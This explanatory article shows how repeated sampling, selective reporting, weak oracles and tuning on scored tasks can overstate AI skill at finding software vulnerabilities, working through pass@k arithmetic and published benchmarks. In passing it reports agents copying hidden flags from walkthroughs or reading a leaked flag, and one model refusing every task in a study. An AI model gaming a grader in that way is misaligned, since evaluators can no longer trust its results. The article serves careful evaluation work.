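# How brute-force sampling and selective reporting can overstate AI skill at finding software vulnerabilities

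## What a claim of AI vulnerability-finding skill asserts

Researchers have two main ways to measure how well an AI system finds software vulnerabilities. They count how many tasks with known answers it solves, or how many new flaws it finds in software in everyday use. Companies, academics and journalists then turn those counts into claims about skill. These claims can overstate the skill that the experiment showed, even when every reported flaw is real. Common reasons are making a very large number of attempts, reporting only the best result, leaving out failures, and tuning the system on the same tasks later used to score it.

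### Vulnerabilities, CVEs and zero-days

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system that someone could exploit or trigger. In software, the weakness is usually a mistake in the code. For example, users of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, could delete other users' projects because the code never checked whether they had permission. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on that flaw and 39 others for which organisations had offered rewards of $10 to $30,485.

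The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program keeps a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID as a unique identifier for one vulnerability. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that people in the field also call the flaw itself "a CVE" once it has an ID. A count of CVEs leaves out real flaws that nobody has disclosed and some that maintainers fixed without publishing an advisory.

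A zero-day is a vulnerability that nobody had reported before. (NIST's *zero day attack* entry defines the attack that exploits such a flaw, but researchers use the word for the flaw too.) Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes finding one in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model. Zero-days are stronger evidence of skill because a model cannot have read about an unpublished flaw in its training data, whereas it may well have read about one that already has a CVE.

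Finding a flaw is also a different skill from exploiting it, which means building an input or a program that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, draws this distinction. A model can be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Its successor in that experiment, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits.

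Test scores often mix the two skills. BountyBench has a Detect task, in which the agent must find a flaw, and an Exploit task, in which it must exploit a flaw described to it. The best agents of early 2025 scored 12.5% on Detect and 67.5% on Exploit, given up to three attempts. But the Detect score measures both skills, because the agent must also prove the flaw with a working exploit. An agent that spotted the right line of code but failed to build the exploit scored nothing.

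### What happens in one run

An agent is a language model that can act as well as write. In BountyBench, it works inside an isolated computer that holds the program's code. It issues a command, reads the output, and chooses the next command, repeating this until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. Zhang and colleagues limited the agents they built themselves to 50 calls to the model. A run, or attempt, is one complete try at one task, from first prompt to final answer.

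A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and working loop. Heelan used none, and gave the o3 model the code through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface, without tools. Most current systems have an elaborate scaffold, and it affects the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 57.5% of BountyBench's Exploit tasks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 67.5% in the researchers' own scaffold. It also ran in its "thinking" mode in the researchers' scaffold, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. Each score applies to a configuration, meaning one combination of model, scaffold, prompt, settings and attempt budget. The attempt budget is the number of runs, tokens or hours that the evaluators allow for each task or target.

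An oracle is then needed to determine whether the reported flaw is real. A reported flaw that is not real is a false positive. The oracle can be a crash detector, a hidden string that only a successful attacker could read, or a human reviewer. For its Exploit tasks, BountyBench runs the agent's exploit on the vulnerable code and on a patched copy, and counts a success if the exploit works on the first and fails on the second. Some flaws have no convenient oracle. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that a logic bug breaks an implicit rule about how the software should behave and rarely triggers the failures that automated tools can detect.

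Two scores are common in this field, pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, both averaged over the tasks. Pass@10, for example, gives the agent ten tries and requires only one to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute scores its hacking challenges by pass@1, while OpenAI has used pass@12 and pass@16 for some of its own. Pass@1 and pass@k scores are not comparable without a correction.

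Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, more tools, larger budgets or extra training. It requires tasks to practise on, which form the development set. A held-out test set contains separate tasks that stay unseen until the final scoring. Without one, it is hard to tell real improvement from overfitting, which is improvement on the scored tasks that does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind.

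### Four claims that one headline can cover

"AI finds most vulnerabilities in test" could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

A claim that an AI agent can find vulnerabilities could be about its single-run success rate. This is the figure that matters to someone who plans to run the agent once on each program, and calculating it requires counting every run, including the failures.

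The claim could instead be about what the system can find within a budget that allows many tries. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example, Anthropic's logic-bug study. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects and gave the model the unpatched source code. They ran each search method three times per bug, let the model submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and counted a bug as found if any input made the patched and unpatched versions behave differently. With the most successful method and no hints, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs in at least one of the three runs. That result is consistent with a single-run success rate anywhere from 17% (11 of 63 runs, if each of the 11 bugs turned up in only one run) to 52% (33 of 63, if each turned up in all three).

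The same study shows how much the task matters. When the researchers told the model which rule the software was supposed to obey, the same method found 20 of the 21 bugs, and a second method, based on informal proofs of correctness, found all of them. A headline could truthfully report 11 or 21, but only 11 is the number of bugs found from the code alone.

A third possibility is a claim about campaign yield, the number of real bugs that a whole project produced. Even this has several answers. Anthropic keeps a public tally of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, with these counts for 2 November 2026:

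| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Given a CVE record | 230 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That rate should not be applied to the other 31,590 candidates, because the programme puts severe findings first, so the reviewed ones are probably not a random sample. The rate also includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix, according to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, so some of those may be false positives. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of one another.

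Removing duplicates and invalid findings can greatly reduce a count. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a study in which the security company Echo ran three models over the same three open-source projects. The models generated 446 findings, but only 121 distinct potential issues remained after Echo removed repeats, false positives and flaws that no attacker could reach. Only one of the 121 came from all three models, so the count also depends on how many different models searched.

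Finally, the headline could be a prediction about new code, which is what most readers want to know and the hardest of the four claims to establish. Results on known bugs are a doubtful guide because the model may remember those bugs. To check for this, Anthropic's researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any source code. In a separate round, they also found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and other software. Those finds show that the methods work on unfamiliar code at least sometimes, but measuring how often would also require counting the places where the models looked and found nothing.

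### An invented example

Suppose a team collects 20 known vulnerabilities and gives an agent ten runs at each, 200 runs in all, with a reliable oracle to check every answer. The agent succeeds in eight of ten runs on four of the tasks, in one of ten on another eight, and in none on the remaining eight. That makes 40 successful runs across 12 tasks. The team wrote its prompts while watching the agent work on these same 20 tasks.

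| Claim | Do the data support it? |
| --- | --- |
| A single run succeeds 20% of the time on these tasks | Yes: 40 of 200 runs |
| Given ten runs per task and a reliable oracle, the agent finds 60% of these flaws | Yes: 12 of 20 tasks |
| The project found 40 vulnerabilities | No: 40 successes, but only 12 different flaws, all of them known already |
| The agent will find 60% of the flaws in other software | No: the team held no tasks back |

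A company that read "agent finds 60% of vulnerabilities" and ran the agent once on each of its own programs would find a smaller share than it expected. One run succeeds a fifth of the time on the original tasks, and the rate could be even lower on the company's code if the prompts were overfitted to those tasks.

Overstatement is this gap between the claim someone makes and the claim the study's design can support. A claim can be overstated even when the model is capable and the bugs are real, as all 12 flaws in the example are. Even if the agent went on to find 70% of the flaws in the next program it examined, the fourth claim in the table would still have been an overstatement when the team published it, because the experiment could not have disproved the claim even if it were false.

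### Strong systems and the pressure to test harder

AI systems are now very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) states that AI can now easily find and exploit the many bugs in most software. Of 21 logic bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The security company Forescout saw a similar improvement across 50 models from many developers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports. In 2025, 55% of models failed its basic vulnerability-research tasks and 93% failed at exploit development. In 2026, every model it tested completed the research tasks, and half could write working exploits on their own.

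OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, reports the largest recent result. One pass of an automated pipeline validated 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine, and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million in model usage, or about $1,270 per flaw. This is a strong claim about yield and about reach within a budget, but it includes no single-run success rate and no estimate of the share of the kernel's flaws that the pipeline missed. Press coverage by Leong (2026), *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, slightly overstates the result by saying that the experiment "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws. The same article reports that the pipeline drafted candidate patches for humans to review.

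Expertise is no longer much of a barrier either. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience took six hours to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use, with the help of two free AI models. One success doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, and a reporter who found nothing in six hours would have had less to report.

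With systems this capable, many evaluators worry more about the opposite error, underelicitation, which means testing a model so weakly that its measured ability falls below its real ability. This could lead them to pass a dangerous model as safe. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that tests without good elicitation may "significantly underestimate" what models can do, and it cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. Its remedies include better prompts, more tools, agent scaffolds, and generating several answers and keeping the best.

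These remedies are sensible, but each gives the evaluator another choice. An evaluator who tries five prompts, three scaffolds and two attempt budgets has 30 configurations. Some will score higher than others by luck alone, and the evaluator will have seen all 30 scores before deciding which to publish.

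## How repeated attempts raise a score

An evaluator can get very different scores from one model by changing only the number of runs. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* cites two of Anthropic's results for that model, released in 2025. It found new vulnerabilities about 5% of the time, and with repeated tests it found them in more than a third of projects, so a headline could accurately use either number.

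### The arithmetic of pass@k

Suppose that a single run finds a particular flaw with probability p, so it misses with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, these probabilities multiply, and all k runs miss with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one run succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an AI has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in a single run, it has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 100 runs. When the chance per run is a small number p, it takes about 0.7/p runs to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

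The evaluator doesn't know p in advance and has to estimate it from n runs, of which c succeeded. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the obvious method, putting c/n into the formula in place of p, gives answers that are too low on average. Suppose a flaw has p = 0.1 and the evaluator makes ten runs. About a third of the time, all ten fail and the evaluator estimates pass@10 as zero, when the true value is 65%. Overestimates from luckier experiments can't make up for this, because no estimate can go above 100%.

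Their alternative has no such bias:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the fraction is the share of those groups in which every run failed. Any given group of k runs has probability (1 − p)^k of being all failures, so the fraction averages to (1 − p)^k over many repetitions of the experiment. For a benchmark, the evaluator applies the formula to each task and averages the results.

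The method needs at least k runs per task, and preferably many more. Chen and colleagues generated 200 answers per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. If a team makes only ten runs per task and reports pass@10, the estimate for each task is either 0 or 1, which is unbiased but very noisy.

The best temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, also depends on k. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, since variety helps when only one of many answers has to be right. An evaluator who tunes a system for many attempts may therefore report a lower single-run score than the system could achieve.

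### Heelan's hundred runs

In May 2025 Heelan sent o3 the same request 100 times. The request included about 3,300 lines of code from ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and asked o3 to look for one class of memory error. He had already found a bug of that class in the code by hand, so he knew what a correct answer looked like.

o3 found the bug in 8 runs. In 66 runs it concluded that the code contained no bug, which was a false negative each time, and another 28 reports were false positives. (These tallies add up to 102 rather than 100. The discrepancy is too small to affect anything below.) Heelan ran two Claude models on the same task, and then tried o3 again with a much longer prompt of about 12,000 lines. Applying the unbiased formula to his counts gives:

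| Test | Finds in 100 runs | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.997 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3,300 lines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

So the same 100 runs support both "o3 misses this bug 92% of the time" and "o3 is almost certain to find this bug in 50 tries". The estimates are also imprecise, because eight successes in 100 runs fit a true rate from about 4% to 15%, which puts pass@10 between 34% and 80%.

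The longer prompt succeeded once, and among its other outputs Heelan noticed a report of a similar bug that he had not known about. This was the zero-day he named in his title. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, links to fixes in the kernel's code.

o3 probably finds this new bug less often than the roughly 1% rate seen in Heelan's runs, because Heelan only learned of the bug when a run happened to find it. Suppose the code held ten unknown bugs, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being found per run. In 100 runs, o3 would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. A bug found once would seem to have a rate of 1%, ten times its real rate, and another 100 runs would probably not find it again.

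Heelan's results are a good example because he published his failures, but they come from a 2025 model. They don't indicate what current models can do, as the many vulnerabilities OpenAI recently found in the same kernel show.

### Why runs are not identical coin flips

The formula for pass@k applies to one task at a time. Applying it to a benchmark's average success rate can give badly wrong answers.

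The invented example in the previous section had a single-run success rate of 20%. If every task had a 20% chance of being solved per run, ten runs would solve 89% of the tasks. The ten runs in the example solved only 60%, because most of the successful runs came from four easy tasks and eight other tasks were never solved. Extra runs don't raise the score on easy tasks that are already solved or on tasks that are impossible for the model.

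*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports a case of this. An AI agent tried to reproduce 100 known Linux kernel bugs, succeeding on 56 in one run and 52 in another. If every bug had been equally likely to be reproduced, the two runs together should have covered about 79, but they covered 63. The researchers then ran the agent again on the 37 bugs it had missed both times. At its average success rate, it would have reproduced about 20 of them, but it reproduced one, and further repetitions added none. Discovering a bug is a different task from reproducing a known one, but an average rate would mislead in the same way.

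When success rates are low, assuming that every problem is equally likely to be solved can greatly overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) generated up to 10,000 answers per problem from several models. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. If each problem had had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each try, 10,000 tries would have solved 86% of them.

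Brown and colleagues also found that the share of problems solved kept rising smoothly as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. This average improves much more slowly than the formula predicts for any one problem, where the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference. A benchmark usually contains some tasks with tiny but non-zero success rates. The model solves the easy tasks early, and the tasks that remain are mostly ones that might need thousands of runs.

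If tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 50% and the share still unsolved after k runs is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten runs. If every task instead had a 50% success rate, the share unsolved after ten runs would be 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that the number of tasks with success rates close to zero determines how fast the share solved rises at large k. They tested this on mathematics problems and on attempts to get past models' safety training. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved faster than the other models and was the only one without a tail of nearly impossible tasks.

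Runs also tend to succeed or fail together because they all use the same model, prompt and view of the code. Heelan already knew where the bug was, so he could choose enough code to give o3 everything it needed to reason about the bug. If he had left out an essential function, all 100 runs would probably have failed, and another 1,000 probably wouldn't have helped.

### The silent-failures study

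Simecek, Cadek and Buran's *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how unreliable a single "no findings" result is. All three work with AISLE, a company that develops AI vulnerability scanners. They collected 50 public CVEs and ran 50 language models ten times on each, 25,000 trials in all. They chose the CVEs so that the same model would find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next.

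The results were overdispersed, meaning they varied more than a plain binomial analysis would predict. That analysis assumes that the strength of the AI model and the difficulty of the CVE determine the chance of success per run. The researchers instead used a Beta-Binomial analysis, which lets the chance for each pairing of model and CVE differ from the predicted value. The parameter κ (kappa) is lower when the chances differ more from the prediction, and the researchers estimated it at about 6.8.

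In the standard form of this analysis, a κ of 6.8 makes the variance of the number of successes in ten runs about 2.2 times what the binomial formula implies, so ordinary error bars are too narrow. Repeated runs also help less than that formula implies. If the predicted success rate for a pairing is 8% per run, the binomial formula gives a 57% chance of at least one success in ten runs. With a κ of 6.8, the chance is 41%, because many pairings with that prediction have a true rate well below 8%.

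In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found high overdispersion outside security too, on a mathematics competition and a tool-use benchmark.

The strongest model was expected to find 26.7 of the 50 CVEs in a single pass. Repeating it until it had at least an 80% chance of finding at least 45 cost $41, while a mix of cheap models met the same target for under $1. Models in a mix can find CVEs that the others miss, whereas the strongest model keeps missing the same ones.

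The filtering limits how far this result generalises. The study kept only CVEs that models found on some runs and missed on others, which are the flaws where repetition helps most. It excluded those that models always find, where a second run wastes money, and those they never find, where more runs don't help. The study is good evidence that flaws with unstable detection exist and that one clean scan proves little about them. It can't show what share of all vulnerabilities behave this way, and $1 is not the price of finding 90% of the flaws in a program.

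*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same company, gives some idea of the difference because it used 95 CVEs that AISLE's scanner had discovered, without selecting for unstable ones. The researchers ran ten inexpensive models four times on each CVE, both with and without an automatically written briefing about the code. With the briefing, there were 21 CVEs that every model found in at least one of its four passes, and 11 that no model found. Across all 80 runs per CVE, the models found 85 of the 95, or 89%, just short of the 90% that the cheap mix easily reached on the filtered set. The test still favoured the models, because an AI system had already found all 95 flaws and the researchers told the models which files to read.

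On this set too, each model found more CVEs in four passes than in one, by roughly 12 to 20. In 62% of the cases where a model found a CVE, it missed that CVE in at least one of its four passes.

### Each extra find costs more

Security researchers knew about this pattern before language models were useful for finding bugs. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs to see how extra computing power affects the results.

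They found that it buys two very different things. Finding the same bugs faster is cheap: with twice the machines, a fuzzer finds them in half the time. In one set of programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would cut the time to find what one machine finds from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. Finding more bugs in the same time is expensive, because each additional bug requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it every time. (The researchers ran real campaigns and then rescaled the clock to simulate more machines, ignoring the cost of coordinating them, so the true returns would be worse.)

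Their explanation uses the same formula as pass@k. If each input has probability p_i of triggering bug i, the expected number of different bugs found after n inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n over all the bugs. The fuzzer finds the common bugs almost immediately, then spends most of its time finding them again before it reaches the rare ones. In 20-second tests on a single machine, one vulnerability appeared in all 20 runs and two others never appeared.

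Heelan, replying to a reader, suggested thinking of language models the same way, as tools that sample from a distribution. Böhme and Falk's law is about fuzzers and may not carry over exactly, but repeated AI scans show the same flattening. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library for Python, by an agent built on GPT-5 mini. The table converts the paper's percentages into approximate counts.

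| Scans | Different locations reported | Added per extra scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 125 to 147 | |
| 3 | 184 | about 24 |
| 5 | 208 | about 12 |
| 10 | 243 | about 7 |

Only 56 locations appeared in all ten scans. These are unconfirmed reports, so the late additions might be rare discoveries or noise. Noise seems a real possibility, because 73% of the findings that the agent judged to be bugs several times within one scan appeared in every scan, compared with 16% of those it judged to be bugs only once.

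Snyk, which sells a conventional code-scanning tool, found a similar split on JavaScript code when it repeated each scan five times (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*). Of the 158 findings that Claude reported and Snyk's tool had also flagged, 134 appeared in all five runs. Models also reported 161 findings that the tool had not flagged, and 80 of these appeared in only one run. Extra runs therefore mostly add less certain findings, which someone has to check.

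Diminishing returns also mean that a cost per bug applies only at the scale where it was measured. A campaign that found 100 bugs for $10,000 will usually not find another 100 in the same code for another $10,000 unless it changes its approach, for example by switching models. On HoF-Bench, one pass from each of the four leading models found 68 CVEs on average, compared with 65 for four passes of the best model.

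Giving each run more time and money doesn't avoid the problem either. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested AI systems on finding business-logic flaws, normally with limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. For ten tasks the researchers raised the limits. Of 139 attempts that went ahead, eight succeeded, and five of those eight had finished within the old limits anyway. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. (Another 21 attempts never got going, nearly all because GPT-6 Astra refused every task, so the experiment reveals nothing about what that model could do.)

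### Would a blind search succeed too?

A sceptic could object that a success after hundreds of runs might reflect only the budget for those runs, not skill, because random typing would also produce a correct bug report given enough tries.

With unlimited tries, even a blind search would eventually find a bug. Brown and colleagues make the same point about any model that gives every possible output some chance of appearing. But a blind search usually needs far too many tries to be practical. At o3's rate of 8%, nine runs give a better than even chance of finding Heelan's bug, while a method with a one in a billion chance per try would need about 700 million tries for the same odds. Weak models can also fail completely. Brown and colleagues tested the eight Pythia models, which had little training on code, on the same programming problems as Gemma-2B, and none solved any of them in 10,000 tries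 per problem.

Success within a feasible number of runs is evidence of some skill. To judge how much, readers need to know what a weaker method would have achieved with the same budget, so a claim that omits this comparison is hard to interpret.

The simplest way to compare models is at equal k. Heelan did this, with 100 runs each, and the table above shows how much the choice of k matters. o3's score is 2.7 times that of Claude Sonnet 3.7 at one run, about twice at ten, and only 1.1 times at 50. At 100 runs both models have found the bug, so their scores are equal. A large k can therefore hide a real difference in skill. Unequal values of k are worse, since Sonnet 3.7 with ten runs (27%) would beat o3 with one (8%). Even at equal k, 8 successes against 3 is weak evidence that o3 is better. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in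 five.

In HoF-Bench, a larger comparison, the ten models found between 38 and 65 of the 95 CVEs with four passes each. GPT-5.6 luna came first with 65 and DeepSeek V4 Flash second with 62. Every model found at least a dozen or so more CVEs with four passes than with one, so luna would have averaged no more than about 53 with one pass. A report that compared DeepSeek's four-pass score with luna's one-pass score would wrongly rank DeepSeek higher.

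A model can also raise its score just by reporting more when unconfirmed findings count toward that score. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) gave every configuration two runs on the same code and counted findings, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, reported 197 findings per run, nearly as many as Claude Opus 5 with 214, and GLM-5.3 reported more than either, with 312.

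Models given the same number of attempts (k) can cost very different amounts to run. In 2024 Brown and colleagues compared models on fixing real software issues, using the same scaffold for each. Five tries with a DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one try with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. The DeepSeek model was the better buy, even though GPT-4o was better per attempt. In HoF-Bench, a newer example, twelve passes spread over three cheap models found 70 CVEs for $66, while four passes of luna found 65 for $128.

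Cost or time is the only sensible basis for comparing an AI model with a fuzzer, because their attempts are so different. Many of the programs in Böhme and Falk's study could process over 1,000 inputs per second. At that speed, a fuzzer would try more than a million inputs in the 20 minutes that *Discovery or Memorization?* normally allowed for one agent run. Heelan reports no fuzzing of the same ksmbd code, so his experiment shows that o3 did better than an older model but not that it did better than fuzzing. If a fuzzer misses a logic bug, it may have lacked an oracle to detect it, in which case the failure would be little evidence that the bug was hard to find.

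### A find is real however many runs it took

The best reply to these corrections is that CVE-2025-37899 was a real flaw in the Linux kernel and needed fixing, whether o3 would report it in one run out of 100 or one out of 10,000. Attackers don't need a high pass@1 either. If a run costs a few cents, a 1% success rate may be enough. Heelan argues that it doesn't matter if 99% of the output is nonsense, as long as there is a way to verify the answers.

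Testing a model with a single run can underelicit its abilities. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that none of the models it tested gave consistent results over three identical rounds. Simecek and colleagues conclude that a single scan understates what a scanner can do. They recommend publishing cumulative results over repeated runs and the number of findings that people would have to review.

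But the reply only defends claims about what a model found, or what it can find within a stated budget. It doesn't support claims that the model is better than a rival that had fewer tries, or that doubling the budget would double the number of bugs found. Judging those claims requires knowing how many runs there were and the results of all of them. Heelan's post reports one remarkable discovery, along with counts from 100 runs for each test on the known bug. Readers can use those counts to work out what ten or 50 runs would have achieved, which they couldn't do from the discovery alone.

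## Why many attempts need a reliable check

A benchmark can use pass@k because its answer key shows which of the k runs was right, but a user with k different answers has to work that out. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents audit and repair real code in 250 tasks without being given a diagnosis. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67% with one attempt and 79% with four. A user who ran it four times and picked one answer at random would still average 67%, and would need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones to gain the other 12 points.

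### The arithmetic of false reports

Suppose each run reports the real flaw with probability t and produces f false reports on average. The chance that at least one of k runs reports the flaw is 1 − (1 − t)^k, the pass@k formula, which never exceeds 1. The expected number of false reports is k × f, which grows without limit as k increases.

Heelan's first test of o3 gives t = 0.08 and f = 0.28:

| Runs | Chance of a find | Expected correct reports | Expected false reports |
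| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 98% | 4 | 14 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 8 | 28 |

These probabilities assume the rate is exactly 8%, so they differ slightly from the pass@k estimates in the previous section. Going from 50 runs to 100 raises the chance of finding the vulnerability by less than two percentage points and adds 14 false reports.

Only 22% of the reports are correct, however many runs the user makes. The correct ones all describe the same flaw, so after the first they are useful only as confirmation. In ten runs, looking only at flaws reported at least twice would usually miss the real one, which would turn up that often only 19% of the time. This method also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake.

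The share of correct reports would be much lower in an ordinary search, because Heelan had picked code that he knew contained a bug. Suppose a user scans ten pieces of code ten times each, and only one piece has a bug. At Heelan's rates, the user should expect 28 false reports and 0.8 correct ones, so under 3% of the reports would be correct.

Extra runs can therefore do more harm than good, even when computing is free. Suppose checking a false report costs a tenth of what a real find is worth, and the user sets the number of runs in advance. In the o3 example, the 13th run is the last one worth making. If an automatic check removed 90% of the false reports and none of the correct ones, the limit would rise to 41 runs.

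Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar limit on ordinary programming problems. They had models write solutions until one passed a benchmark's own tests, then used a larger set of hidden tests to check whether that solution was correct. A correct solution earned one point, and a wrong one that had passed lost between zero and eight points. With a penalty of four points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

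False passes also became more common as the number of tries grew, even though no try affected the next. The later tries went mostly to hard problems, where a passing answer was more likely to be a wrong one that the tests had failed to catch. (The increase was steep for some models and gentle for others, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.)

If someone keeps sampling until an answer passes a check, their chance of being right is at most the share of passing answers that are correct. For some weak models, this share was below GPT-4o's score with a single try, so no number of tries would have let them catch up. A user who stopped at o3's first report would be right at most 22% of the time, or 74% with the check that removes 90% of false reports. The figure of five tries shouldn't be applied to current models or to finding flaws, because it comes from outdated 2024 models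 writing code. The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any check that sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

### What each kind of oracle lets through

| Oracle | What a pass shows | What it can wrongly accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash detector | Something failed on this input | A different bug, or a crash in the agent's own test code |
| Hidden flag | The agent obtained a secret | A different flaw, or a flag that leaked |
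| Comparison with a patched build | The input works only on the unpatched version | An unrelated bug that the patch also happens to block |
| Second model as judge | Another model found the evidence convincing | A convincing report that is wrong |
| Human review | A person found the evidence convincing | The same, though usually less often |

Crash detectors work well for memory errors because developers can build a program with extra checks that stop it at the first illegal memory access. But the detectors can be poor at identifying whose bug caused the crash. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent writes a test program that contains a memory bug of its own. The test program crashes, and the grader credits the agent with finding a vulnerability in the target.

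An agent must do more than crash a program to get a hidden flag, but getting the flag is evidence of skill only if the flag stays hidden until then. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, caught agents copying flags from online walkthroughs. In another case, someone had accidentally left a flag in a configuration file that the agents could read.

Comparison with a patched build ties the result to one particular flaw, but it needs a patch, so it can't confirm a zero-day. *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, breaks exploitation into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), it uses the patched build for the lower levels. At the higher levels, the exploit has to answer challenges repeatedly while the program's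 memory layout changes. The benchmark's designers avoided model judges because a judge may confuse claiming a capability with demonstrating it.

Model judges can handle questions that no simple test covers, and they improve with better information. CAISI's reviewer models spotted illegitimate solutions more reliably when given the intended solution for comparison. Human experts aren't perfect either. In *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people with at least six years of programming experience each judged 50 warnings about C and C++ code and disagreed on seven.

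There is no general automatic way to confirm logic bugs, such as the missing permission check in Lunary. Researchers can still score known bugs against a patched version of the software. For a new bug, a person or a model first has to write down the rule the software should obey, and may get it wrong. Weak cryptography is similarly hard to confirm because whether an algorithm is too weak can depend on what it protects.

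### The same runs under two oracles

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the oracle matters. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent received a known vulnerability in real software, an input that triggers it, and two hours to develop a working exploit. The target held a flag that the agent could read only by running code without permission. An attempt counted as a success if the agent read the flag and an AI judge found, from the record of the run, that it had used the vulnerability named in the task.

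| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the intended vulnerability | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

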